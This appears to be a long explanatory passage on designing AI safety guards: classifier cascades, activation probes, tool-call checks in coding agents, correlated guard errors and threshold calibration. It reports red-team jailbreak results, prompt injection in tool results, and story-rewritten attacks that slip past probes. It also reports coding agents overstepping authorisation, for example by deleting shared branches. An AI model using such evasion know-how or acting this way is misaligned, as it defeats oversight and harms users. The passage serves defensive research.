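Their replacement was a single exchange classifier, which checks the question first and then reads the answer in batches as it grows, with the question still in view. It reuses its earlier computations, which limits the compute needed for repeated checks. The team took an ordinary input classifier and let it read the answer as well, without training it specially for the job, so what the classifier could read was one of the main differences from the old design. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair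 of classifiers because a larger model now had to read every answer.

To compare the designs, the team paid red-teamers to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers to more than five of the eight questions scored at least half as high for detail as those from a model without safeguards. Red-teamers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, which is a little under half the rate.

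### A cheap check before an expensive one

The extra 50% led the team to try a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *e*, the average cost is

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

In this version, the first-stage classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Counting the second stage's cost as 1, that gives

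*C* = 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433

The cascade therefore uses less than half the compute of running the better classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the cascade's compute, so making the second stage more efficient would save little.

On a scale where the original pair of classifiers costs 100, the exchange classifier costs 150 and the cascade 27.8. The cascade can't take credit for the whole drop. Working back from 27.8, the new second-stage classifier would cost about 64 if it read everything, so newer models and more efficient software had already brought the cost down from 150 before the cascade saved anything. (Cunningham and colleagues put that earlier saving at threefold, which would imply 50 instead of 64, so their rounded figures don't quite fit together.)

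A first stage can have a high false-alarm rate because a false alarm only triggers a second check. A miss matters more because the second stage never checks that exchange. The team therefore set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and accepted the extra checks on harmless traffic.

Saving computation doesn't always save time. Chen's guard can also run as a cascade, with a simple classifier on an ordinary processor and the stronger model on the specialised chip. In a test, the simple classifier settled 123 of 130 questions. But the cascade took about 42 milliseconds on average, nearly twice as long as sending everything to the chip, because every question first went through the simple classifier, which was slower than the stronger model. This cascade makes sense if the chip is scarce.

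### How a probe turns activations into a score

The final version of Anthropic's system replaces the first-stage classifier with a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it guards. The model has to compute these numbers anyway to write its answer, and the probe only has to combine them. For the token at position *t*, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

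*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*

Here *h*ₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A positive *z*ₜ points towards harm and a negative one away from it. To express this as a number between 0 and 1, the probe uses the sigmoid function:

*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

A *z*ₜ of 0 gives 0.5, 3 gives about 0.95, and −3 gives about 0.05. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

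A single odd token could push this score over the threshold and stop a harmless answer. During training, the probe therefore averages *z* over the last 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, that one token alone would give a *p* above 0.999, but the average is −3.25, which gives about 0.04. In use, the team switched to a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

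Smoothing delays detection. Suppose an answer becomes harmful and its token scores jump from −4 to 4. The 16-token average doesn't turn positive until the ninth harmful token, by which time the user may have read the first eight. A longer average would be less affected by stray tokens but would react even later. Among the lengths tested, about 16 worked best.

Training is awkward because each exchange has just one label, harmful or harmless, although most of a harmful exchange may be unobjectionable. Take two answers that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would pull the score for that paragraph up because of one answer and down because of the other, so it would end up near 0.5 for text with nothing wrong in it. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each position its own weight in training:

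*q*ₜ = e^(*s*ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(*s*ᵤ/τ)

In this formula, *s*ₜ is the smoothed score at position *t*, the sum runs over all positions *u* in the exchange, and τ sets how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. With τ at 1, the value the paper uses, two positions with scores of 3 and −3 would get 99.75% and 0.25% of the weight. The probe can score the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the danger appears. If it gives a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange, that mistake gets most of the weight. This weighting suits a guard that checks an answer as it streams, since one false alarm is enough to cut the answer off.

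On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The two text classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, while the probe's mistakes overlapped less with theirs.

In the final system, a high probe score sends the exchange to the external classifier without yet stopping the answer. The decision then depends on both, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and cost almost nothing itself, so the cascade formula gives

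*C* ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 64 ≈ 3.5

which matches the relative cost that Cunningham and colleagues report. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this adds roughly 1% to the computing cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The price is close coupling. The team's experimental probe read Claude Sonnet 4, while the production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses that model's activations.

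### Comparing the four arrangements

| Arrangement | Model guarded | Relative compute | High-risk findings | Red-team queries | Findings per 1,000 queries | Share of production traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
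| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The evidence on compute is strong, because the differences are large and arithmetic explains most of them. The refusal rates in the last column need more careful reading. The final system's rate of 0.05%, or about one query in 2,000, comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system ran on real traffic and recorded its verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the more recent pair of classifiers in the table refused only 0.073%, and the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade refused less than the final system. The flag rate also doesn't measure misses, and nobody knows how many harmful exchanges passed through unflagged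 that month.

The evidence on safety is weaker because the counts are so small. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the original pair, its 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 findings on average, but they would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison with the two-stage cascade is weaker still, because at the cascade's rate one or none would turn up almost half the time. Even these figures assume that findings are independent, while in practice one skilled person may discover several related attacks.

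The team also changed much more than the placement. The guarded model changed twice, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers determine most of a system's robustness. They built the later classifiers from newer models. For the last two systems, they raised the maximum reward to $35,000, shifted payments towards attacks that worked on many questions, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the scoring criteria. The better rewards and guidance probably made red-teamers more effective, while the newer classifiers probably made their task harder, so it isn't clear which systems the changes favour overall.

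Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme also found attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked across the questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. At most, the red-team figures support the conclusions that giving a classifier both sides of the exchange probably helped, and that the final system, which uses much less compute, showed no sign of being less safe.

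### Checking a tool call before it runs

A guard can stop an answer halfway and leave the user with only part of it, but it often can't stop an action halfway. Once an agent has deleted the only copy of a database or sent a password to a stranger, the guard can't undo it. For actions like these, the guard has to sit between the model and the software that carries out its proposals, and that software has to wait for the guard's verdict.

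Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard of this kind for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. Claude Code used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of the requests, and Anthropic worried that many had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides for them. The actions it is meant to catch include some that Anthropic's own agents had taken with no attacker involved, such as deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction.

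The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder before they run. File reads skip this check because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder skip it because developers can review them through version control, software that records each change. The delay therefore falls mostly on actions that would be harder to undo. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says users may notice a small effect on cost and waiting time.

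The classifier is a cascade too. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

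The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions that the first had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook a loosely worded request, or the approval of an earlier action, for permission to do something more drastic. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only those that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later.

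Anthropic's classifier for agent actions worked better when it read less, whereas the exchange classifier improved on its predecessors by reading more. The action classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed actions. It doesn't read the agent's own explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action it should block, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. In tests, adding both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up, because it doesn't see tool results.

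Since then, Anthropic has given the classifier context from more reliable sources. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier now receives the current state of the code before a command that could discard unsaved work, and information on whether an upload's destination is public or private. These are facts about the system that the agent can't distort through its own account of what it is doing. After Anthropic made such changes in response to synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

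The same post compares the classifier with the people it replaces. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one permission request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would, and Anthropic had deliberately chosen obviously dangerous commands. The study is good evidence against relying on people who approve requests out of habit, but it provides little evidence about ambiguous actions, where the classifier's real misses were concentrated. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

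An outside stress test seems to have produced a much less favourable result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary to be read with some caution, reports that auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond what the user had authorised. Among the kinds of action the classifier checks, the miss rate was about 70%. The test deliberately varied features such as how much an action would affect, so these rates don't predict performance in ordinary work. But the gap between them suggests that some of the harmful actions went through routes that skip the classifier, so a better classifier wouldn't catch them.

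OpenAI puts the check in a slightly different place, at the boundary of a sandbox that limits which files and networks its coding agent, Codex, can access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that reviews only Codex's requests to go outside the sandbox. If the reviewer misjudges one request, the sandbox still restricts everything else Codex does. On its alignment blog, OpenAI says it tests the reviewer's safety on synthetically altered examples because its own traffic contains too few damaging actions. Anthropic, with its 52 real cases, evidently has the same shortage.

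### Moving a guard to a position it wasn't trained for

A classifier that works well on chat text often performs poorly when it is put in front of an agent's tools. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a text-safety classifier, in both roles. It missed 15% of a curated set of violations, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. On a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions for agents that use tools, it missed 46% at almost the same false-alarm rate. The classifier was trained to recognise harmful content, but an action can be harmful without containing any. For example, a bank transfer that the customer didn't want looks like any other transfer.

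The mismatch can also cause false alarms. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes a security design for agents, tested a classifier trained on malicious text on 50 legitimate actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 14 ordinary steps, such as writing a file or sending an email, each time with complete confidence. When those types of action skipped the classifier and went to a slower check that considered the context, the system blocked none of the 50.

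Training a guard for its position helps, but judging whether an action is safe remains hard. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a guard built to read an agent's context and next action before the action runs. Of the guard's 575 mistakes, 307 were false alarms and 268 were misses. It often raised a false alarm because something suspicious had appeared earlier, even though the agent had dealt with it safely. The misses had more varied causes. In some, the guard misunderstood what a tool does. In others, the workflow was dangerous as a whole, though no single step looked wrong.

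Guard placement also matters in robots. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Llama Guard at two points in a simulated robot's control process. It raised false alarms on 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked the perception stage and on 18.39% when it checked the planning stage. Giving another guard the robot's camera image at the planning stage cut its false alarms from 26.76% to 18.12%, but the image also made signs of danger less prominent, which helped attacks get through. Delay varied even more than accuracy. Tasks took about 20 times as long with the slowest guard as with none, which would be too slow for a warehouse truck that has to brake for a pedestrian.

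### Reading the log afterwards

A check on the log runs too late to affect the request it examines, so for that request it is only a monitor. But it can use a slow, expensive model and examine a whole session at once. Unlike a check at any earlier position, it can also read what happened after an action ran. For example, the log may show what a delete command destroyed, which a guard in front of the command could only predict.

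Anthropic used this position to examine Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for how much harm had occurred and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison favours auto mode's classifier, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode led to harm in ordinary use.

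The log can still improve the guards that come before it. Some of the 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's test set had run without anyone objecting, and a later review found them. Without those records, the company would have had even fewer real cases for measuring how often its tool-call guard misses one.

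## Combining layers and setting thresholds

Even with two stages, Anthropic's tool-call guard missed 17% of the dangerous actions in its test set. An obvious remedy is to add another guard. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the general argument for this layering, which engineers call defence in depth. No single safety technique is reliable enough, so a system should have several in case some fail. How much an extra layer helps depends on whether it catches what the others miss.

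### What a second guard adds

Suppose a chat service runs two guards on every request and blocks the request if either flags it. Each guard misses 10% of unsafe requests. To find how often both miss, let *X*₁ be 1 when the first guard misses an unsafe request and 0 when it catches it, and define *X*₂ likewise for the second guard. Both miss only when *X*₁*X*₂ = 1, so the joint miss rate is the average of *X*₁*X*₂ over unsafe requests.

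The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The averages here are the miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This gives

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

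If two guards each miss 10% and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, they miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second guard still catches nearly half of what the first misses, but the combined miss rate is 5.5 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

Correlations can mislead when the miss rates differ. If one guard misses 1% and the other 10%, their correlation can't exceed about 0.30, and at that value the weaker guard catches nothing that the stronger one misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, also point out that the formula holds only when both guards check the same input. It doesn't apply if one layer rewrites the prompt before passing it to the next.

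In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) counted joint misses for guards that check an agent's actions before they run. The test set included 560 actions that the guards should have blocked. One guard was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Each guard's miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
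| Pattern list and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges' results imply a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also converts joint miss rates into the number of independent guards that would do equally well. The two judges together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent guards, while the pattern list and the judge together are equivalent to about two.

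This result probably overstates how well the pattern list works, because its developers tuned it on part of the test set and added patterns after it failed on another part. On a third part, from a field the patterns didn't target, it missed 52.9%. The study also didn't include anyone trying to get past the guards, and an attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

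A guard's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to other guards. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, on a stricter count that treats asking for human review as a miss, but they caught nothing that had got past three judges together. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% by itself, yet it caught two or three actions that had got past three judges, whichever three Yang chose.

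The results also depend on whether a request for human review counts as a catch. When these requests were not counted, the main pattern list caught 17 to 28 of the actions that three judges had missed, while a fourth judge caught at most 13. When they were counted, the pattern list's advantage nearly disappeared. The right count depends on whether the service has people to review those actions in time.

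### Why guards miss the same cases

Two guards can fail together even if the teams that built them shared nothing, simply because some requests are harder to judge. Suppose one unsafe request in ten is hard, and each guard misses 73% of the hard requests and 3% of the others. Each guard then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both guards miss

0.1 × 0.73² + 0.9 × 0.03² = 5.4%

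which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use this idea to explain experiments in which separately developed programs failed on the same inputs. If one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

The overlap can be worse when the guards' models share an origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models and found that they agreed more often when the models had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other's technology, gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. Upgrading both guards to more accurate models could therefore lower each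 one's miss rate while making the second guard less useful as a check on the first.

Guards bought from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes. These figures don't carry over directly to guards, because forecasting is a different task from detecting danger, but they are a good reason not to assume that guards from different suppliers fail independently.

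Guards also fail together when they depend on the same inputs. If two detectors that look for people on the warehouse truck's route share a camera, a dirty lens will blind both, even if they have different developers. A dirty camera lens wouldn't affect a laser scanner. In the chat service, a probe and a text classifier get different information about the same exchange, which may explain why Anthropic found that their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers.

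It is hard to tell how much of a correlation comes from similar guards and how much from hard cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and attacked each safeguard separately. They first ran the same attack twice against the model with no safeguards. The two runs succeeded on much the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62, because some kinds of harmful answer are easier to get from the model than others. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' correlation to difficulty, depending on the method.

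For a designer, the number of dangerous cases that get past every guard matters more than the cause. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, one safeguard, a language model that classifies prompts and answers, cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. The next best cut it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. The seven layers were therefore not much better than the classifier alone, and a second kind of attack got past the classifier 19% of the time.

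### A channel simple enough to be perfect

In one arrangement, a designer can multiply two probabilities without measuring a correlation. Littlewood and Rushby developed the argument for this from experience with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

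Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby describe B as "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail in the critical way however long it operates. The reactor can stay running when it should shut down only if A fails on that occasion and B is imperfect. To be cautious, they assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. But whether B has a fault doesn't vary from one demand to the next. A's failure suggests that this demand was hard, but it doesn't make a fault in B more likely. The probabilities therefore multiply:

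P(system fails) ≤ *p*ᴀ × *q*ʙ

Here *p*ᴀ is the chance that A fails on a demand, and *q*ʙ is the chance that B has any critical fault. The same step doesn't work with two fallible channels, because a demand hard enough to make A fail is also more likely to make B fail. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also limit the product to special cases in which one channel is sufficiently simple.

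If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the product is 1 in 100,000. Assessors also have to allow for something that defeats both channels, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding 1 in 100,000 for this, which brings the total to about 2 in 100,000. If both channels' figures improved to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because the allowance for shared failures would not change.

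A learned guard rarely qualifies as possibly perfect. To qualify, a channel must be simple and have a specification that captures the danger, and ideally a proof that it meets that specification. A learned guard normally meets none of these conditions, and testing usually reveals failures that rule out perfection. Under Littlewood and Rushby's rule, developers must replace the whole channel if final testing reveals even one failure. A chat guard with a measured miss rate of 10% is certainly imperfect, so *q*ʙ is 1 and the formula counts no benefit from it. The guard may still prevent a great deal of harm, but joint tests are needed to establish that.

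Some conventional parts of both systems are better candidates. A bumper switch that cuts the truck's motor might be simple enough, and a permission check that denies an agent access to a payment tool might be too. A small neural network could qualify in principle if engineers could specify its task exactly and prove that the network performs it.

### How false alarms add up

Letting either of two guards block a request reduces misses, but it also adds false alarms. Five guards that each flag 1% of safe traffic independently will together flag

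1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

Correlation helps here. If all five guards flag the same safe requests, the total stays at 1%.

A designer can instead require two guards to agree before the service blocks anything. The table compares the rules for guards that each miss 10% of unsafe requests and flag 1% of safe ones. For simplicity, it uses the same correlation for both kinds of error.

| Rule | Correlation | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
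|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One guard alone | – | 10% | 1% |
| Either guard can block | 0 | 1% | 2.0% |
| Either guard can block | 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Both guards must agree | 0 | 19% | 0.01% |
| Both guards must agree | 0.5 | 14.5% | 0.5% |

Under either rule, the more correlated the two guards are, the more the pair behaves like a single guard. Requiring agreement makes sense when false alarms are the bigger problem. In a small experiment, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) combined a monitor that read a model's internal features with a handwritten rule. The monitor raised some false alarms, but the handwritten rule didn't fire on any of those cases, so requiring both to fire removed them all. Anthropic's tool-call guard also blocks an action only when both of its stages flag it.

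Testing layers separately can also give a wrong estimate of how often the combined system will refuse harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate tests that their seven safeguards would together refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the assembled system refused 83%. They had set each adjustable safeguard to block only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but that rate didn't hold for other harmless text.

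Preventing false alarms can also disable a useful warning. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded that warning unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms, since a working fuel computer had better data. One of the fuel computers had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps, but the system still rated it the healthier of the two.

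### When most flags are wrong

In the earlier example of a chat guard with a 1% false-alarm rate, most flags were wrong because unsafe requests were rare. A much lower false-alarm rate doesn't necessarily change that. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 95% of harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the guard flags 95 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 999,900 safe ones. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

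95 / (95 + 500) ≈ 16%

Catching every harmful request would raise the share of flags that are correct to only about 17%. To make half of the flags correct, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.0095%, less than a fifth of its original value.

Whether 16% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Banning 595 accounts would punish about 500 innocent users, but sending 595 exchanges to a slower classifier or a human reviewer might be reasonable, since neither would have to search through a million. The second check has to do well on the requests that confused the first, though, and its performance on ordinary traffic may be a poor predictor of that.

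Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, argue for testing detectors at the low false-alarm rates that a real service needs. A detector can score most attacks above most harmless prompts and still score many attacks below the threshold such a service has to use. In their comparison, the best detector changed between test settings. Because neural networks are often overconfident, a threshold of 0.99 doesn't mean that 99% of flags will be correct.

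### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

With one threshold, a guard has to treat a score just above it very differently from one just below. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested a rule with two thresholds in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system allows a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and blocks it if the score is above the upper one. For scores in between, a larger language model decides.

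Anthropic's cascade sends every exchange with a high probe score to a second classifier, while this rule lets the probe block a request by itself if the score is high enough. Skipping the second classifier saves computation on obvious attacks, but leaves the probe's highest-scoring false alarms unchecked.

The right thresholds depend on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses, and gave less weight to false alarms on legitimate security questions. They had previously given misses a fifth as much weight. Under the earlier weighting, the probe design they selected flagged 0.21% of short ordinary prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks. Under the later one, it flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%.

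To find good pairs of thresholds, the team started by sending every request to the larger model. They then let the probe take over requests from both ends of its score range, starting wherever this added the least error per model call saved. Sometimes the probe was right where the larger model was wrong, so handing over more requests reduced the error. A service could switch randomly between two pairs of thresholds to meet an exact budget, but an attacker could then repeat a request until it got through. The lowest-error setting never requires randomness.

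At that setting, the probe handled most requests and sent 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that such a cascade can beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

These figures are inconsistent if every request costs the same, because sending 8% of requests to Flash would cut the cost only about twelvefold. An appendix gives the share as about 3%, which would cut it about thirtyfold. The fiftyfold figure may come from a different setting, or the requests sent on may have been shorter than average. Either way, the saving is large. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap for most of the settings compared.

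### Why the probes failed on long prompts

The team trained most of its probes on short prompts, because training on long ones takes a lot of compute. They then hid harmful requests in computer code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A simple probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88%.

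The simple probe failed because the harmless text diluted the signal. Suppose a harmful request contains 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. With 200 other tokens, the average score is 1, which indicates harm. With 900,000, it is almost exactly −1.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores within a ten-token window, moves the window along the prompt, and keeps the highest average. The rest of the prompt can't dilute that average, and the probe missed only 3% of the long attacks. However, a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of windows, and any of them can raise a false alarm, just as any one of five guards can block a request. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, while a related design that used the highest-scoring individual tokens flagged 82% but missed practically none of the long attacks.

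An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, with a miss rate of 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much to train. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is smaller than Flash but still far more expensive than a probe, missed 55% of the long attacks, so a larger model isn't necessarily a safer choice here.

### Attackers who adapt

The new designs helped much less against attackers who change their approach. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories containing the harmful request, and checked that the answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these, compared with 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known tricks. Flash missed 21%, but in a cascade it never receives a rewritten attack that scores below the probe's lower threshold.

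In a more extreme case, one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes separated harmful from harmless prompts well in ordinary tests but blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack had moved their scores into the harmless range.

An attacker can also try again. In the Gemini study, starting over several times worked better than using the same number of attempts to refine one attack with feedback. About 20% of first attempts succeeded with the original attack prompt. If every attempt at every request had that chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time. The true figure is lower because some requests are harder than others, but a miss rate per attempt still understates what a persistent user can obtain.

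### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Distribution-free risk control is a group of statistical methods for choosing a setting that keeps the miss rate below a set limit, without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. Minimising a weighted error doesn't ensure this. The designer chooses a maximum miss rate α and an acceptable chance δ that the method will approve a setting that exceeds it, then tests settings on labelled attacks that weren't used to build the guard.

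Suppose α and δ are both 5%, and the test set contains 500 attacks. If a guard misses 16 of them, its measured miss rate is 3.2%. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on an unknown proportion, gives an upper limit just below 5%, so the threshold passes. With 17 misses, the upper limit is just above 5% and the threshold fails. The designer starts with a very cautious threshold and loosens it for as long as it passes, which lets through as much harmless traffic as the test allows.

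This requires a score, but many commercial language models return only a verdict. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the instructions that turn a general model into a guard. In the simpler of its procedures, software uses separate training data to write a pool of candidate prompts. The designer tests every candidate and, from those that pass, picks the one that lets through the most harmless requests.

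Testing many candidates increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. With ten candidates, the usual correction divides δ by ten, so a prompt may miss at most 12 of the 500 attacks instead of 16. If no candidate passes, the procedure returns nothing, and the designer needs better candidates or more test data.

The second procedure uses the test results to write better prompts. This would normally undermine the guarantee, because the prompts would gradually adapt to the particular attacks in the test set, so the procedure reveals very little about that set. It estimates a prompt's miss rate from training data, then uses the test set only to confirm the estimate or, if that fails, to return a rounded figure. Each check uses up part of the allowed error, and the search stops when too little remains. In experiments on four datasets, the selected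 prompts stayed within their miss-rate limits on new test data.

The same method can test a whole stack of guards. A designer who counts the attacks that get past every layer doesn't need to know how the layers' misses are correlated. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 1%, the designer needs to run 299 attacks and have the stack stop all of them.

The guarantee depends on the test attacks being independent samples from the same distribution as the attacks the guard will face. It also covers only the average miss rate over that distribution. If 3% of attacks use a code that the guard never recognises, the guard can miss all of them and still meet a 5% limit. The calibration can also become outdated as traffic changes.

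An attacker can break the assumption by looking for whatever the test set left out. In a test with about 17,000 examples, the selected Gemini probe missed 2.4% of the attacks that used known tricks. If those examples had been the calibration set, the probe would easily have met a 5% limit on missed attacks, but it would then have missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories.

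## Pairing a learned controller with a monitor and a safe fallback

Extra guards and better thresholds let fewer dangers through, but when a guard fires, the system still needs a safe action and enough time to complete it. The Simplex architecture accounts for that time in its rule for switching to a verified fallback.

### How the Simplex architecture works

The architecture has three parts. The high-performance controller normally runs the system. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. The verified controller is the fallback. It may be slow or clumsy, but engineers have shown that it keeps the system safe for a known range of starting conditions. The decision module chooses which controller's commands reach the motors.

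The decision module repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. It reads the system's current state, such as its position and speed.
2. It receives the high-performance controller's next command.
3. It works out which states the system could reach before the next check.
4. If the verified controller could keep the system safe from all of those states, it lets the command through. Otherwise it switches to the verified controller.

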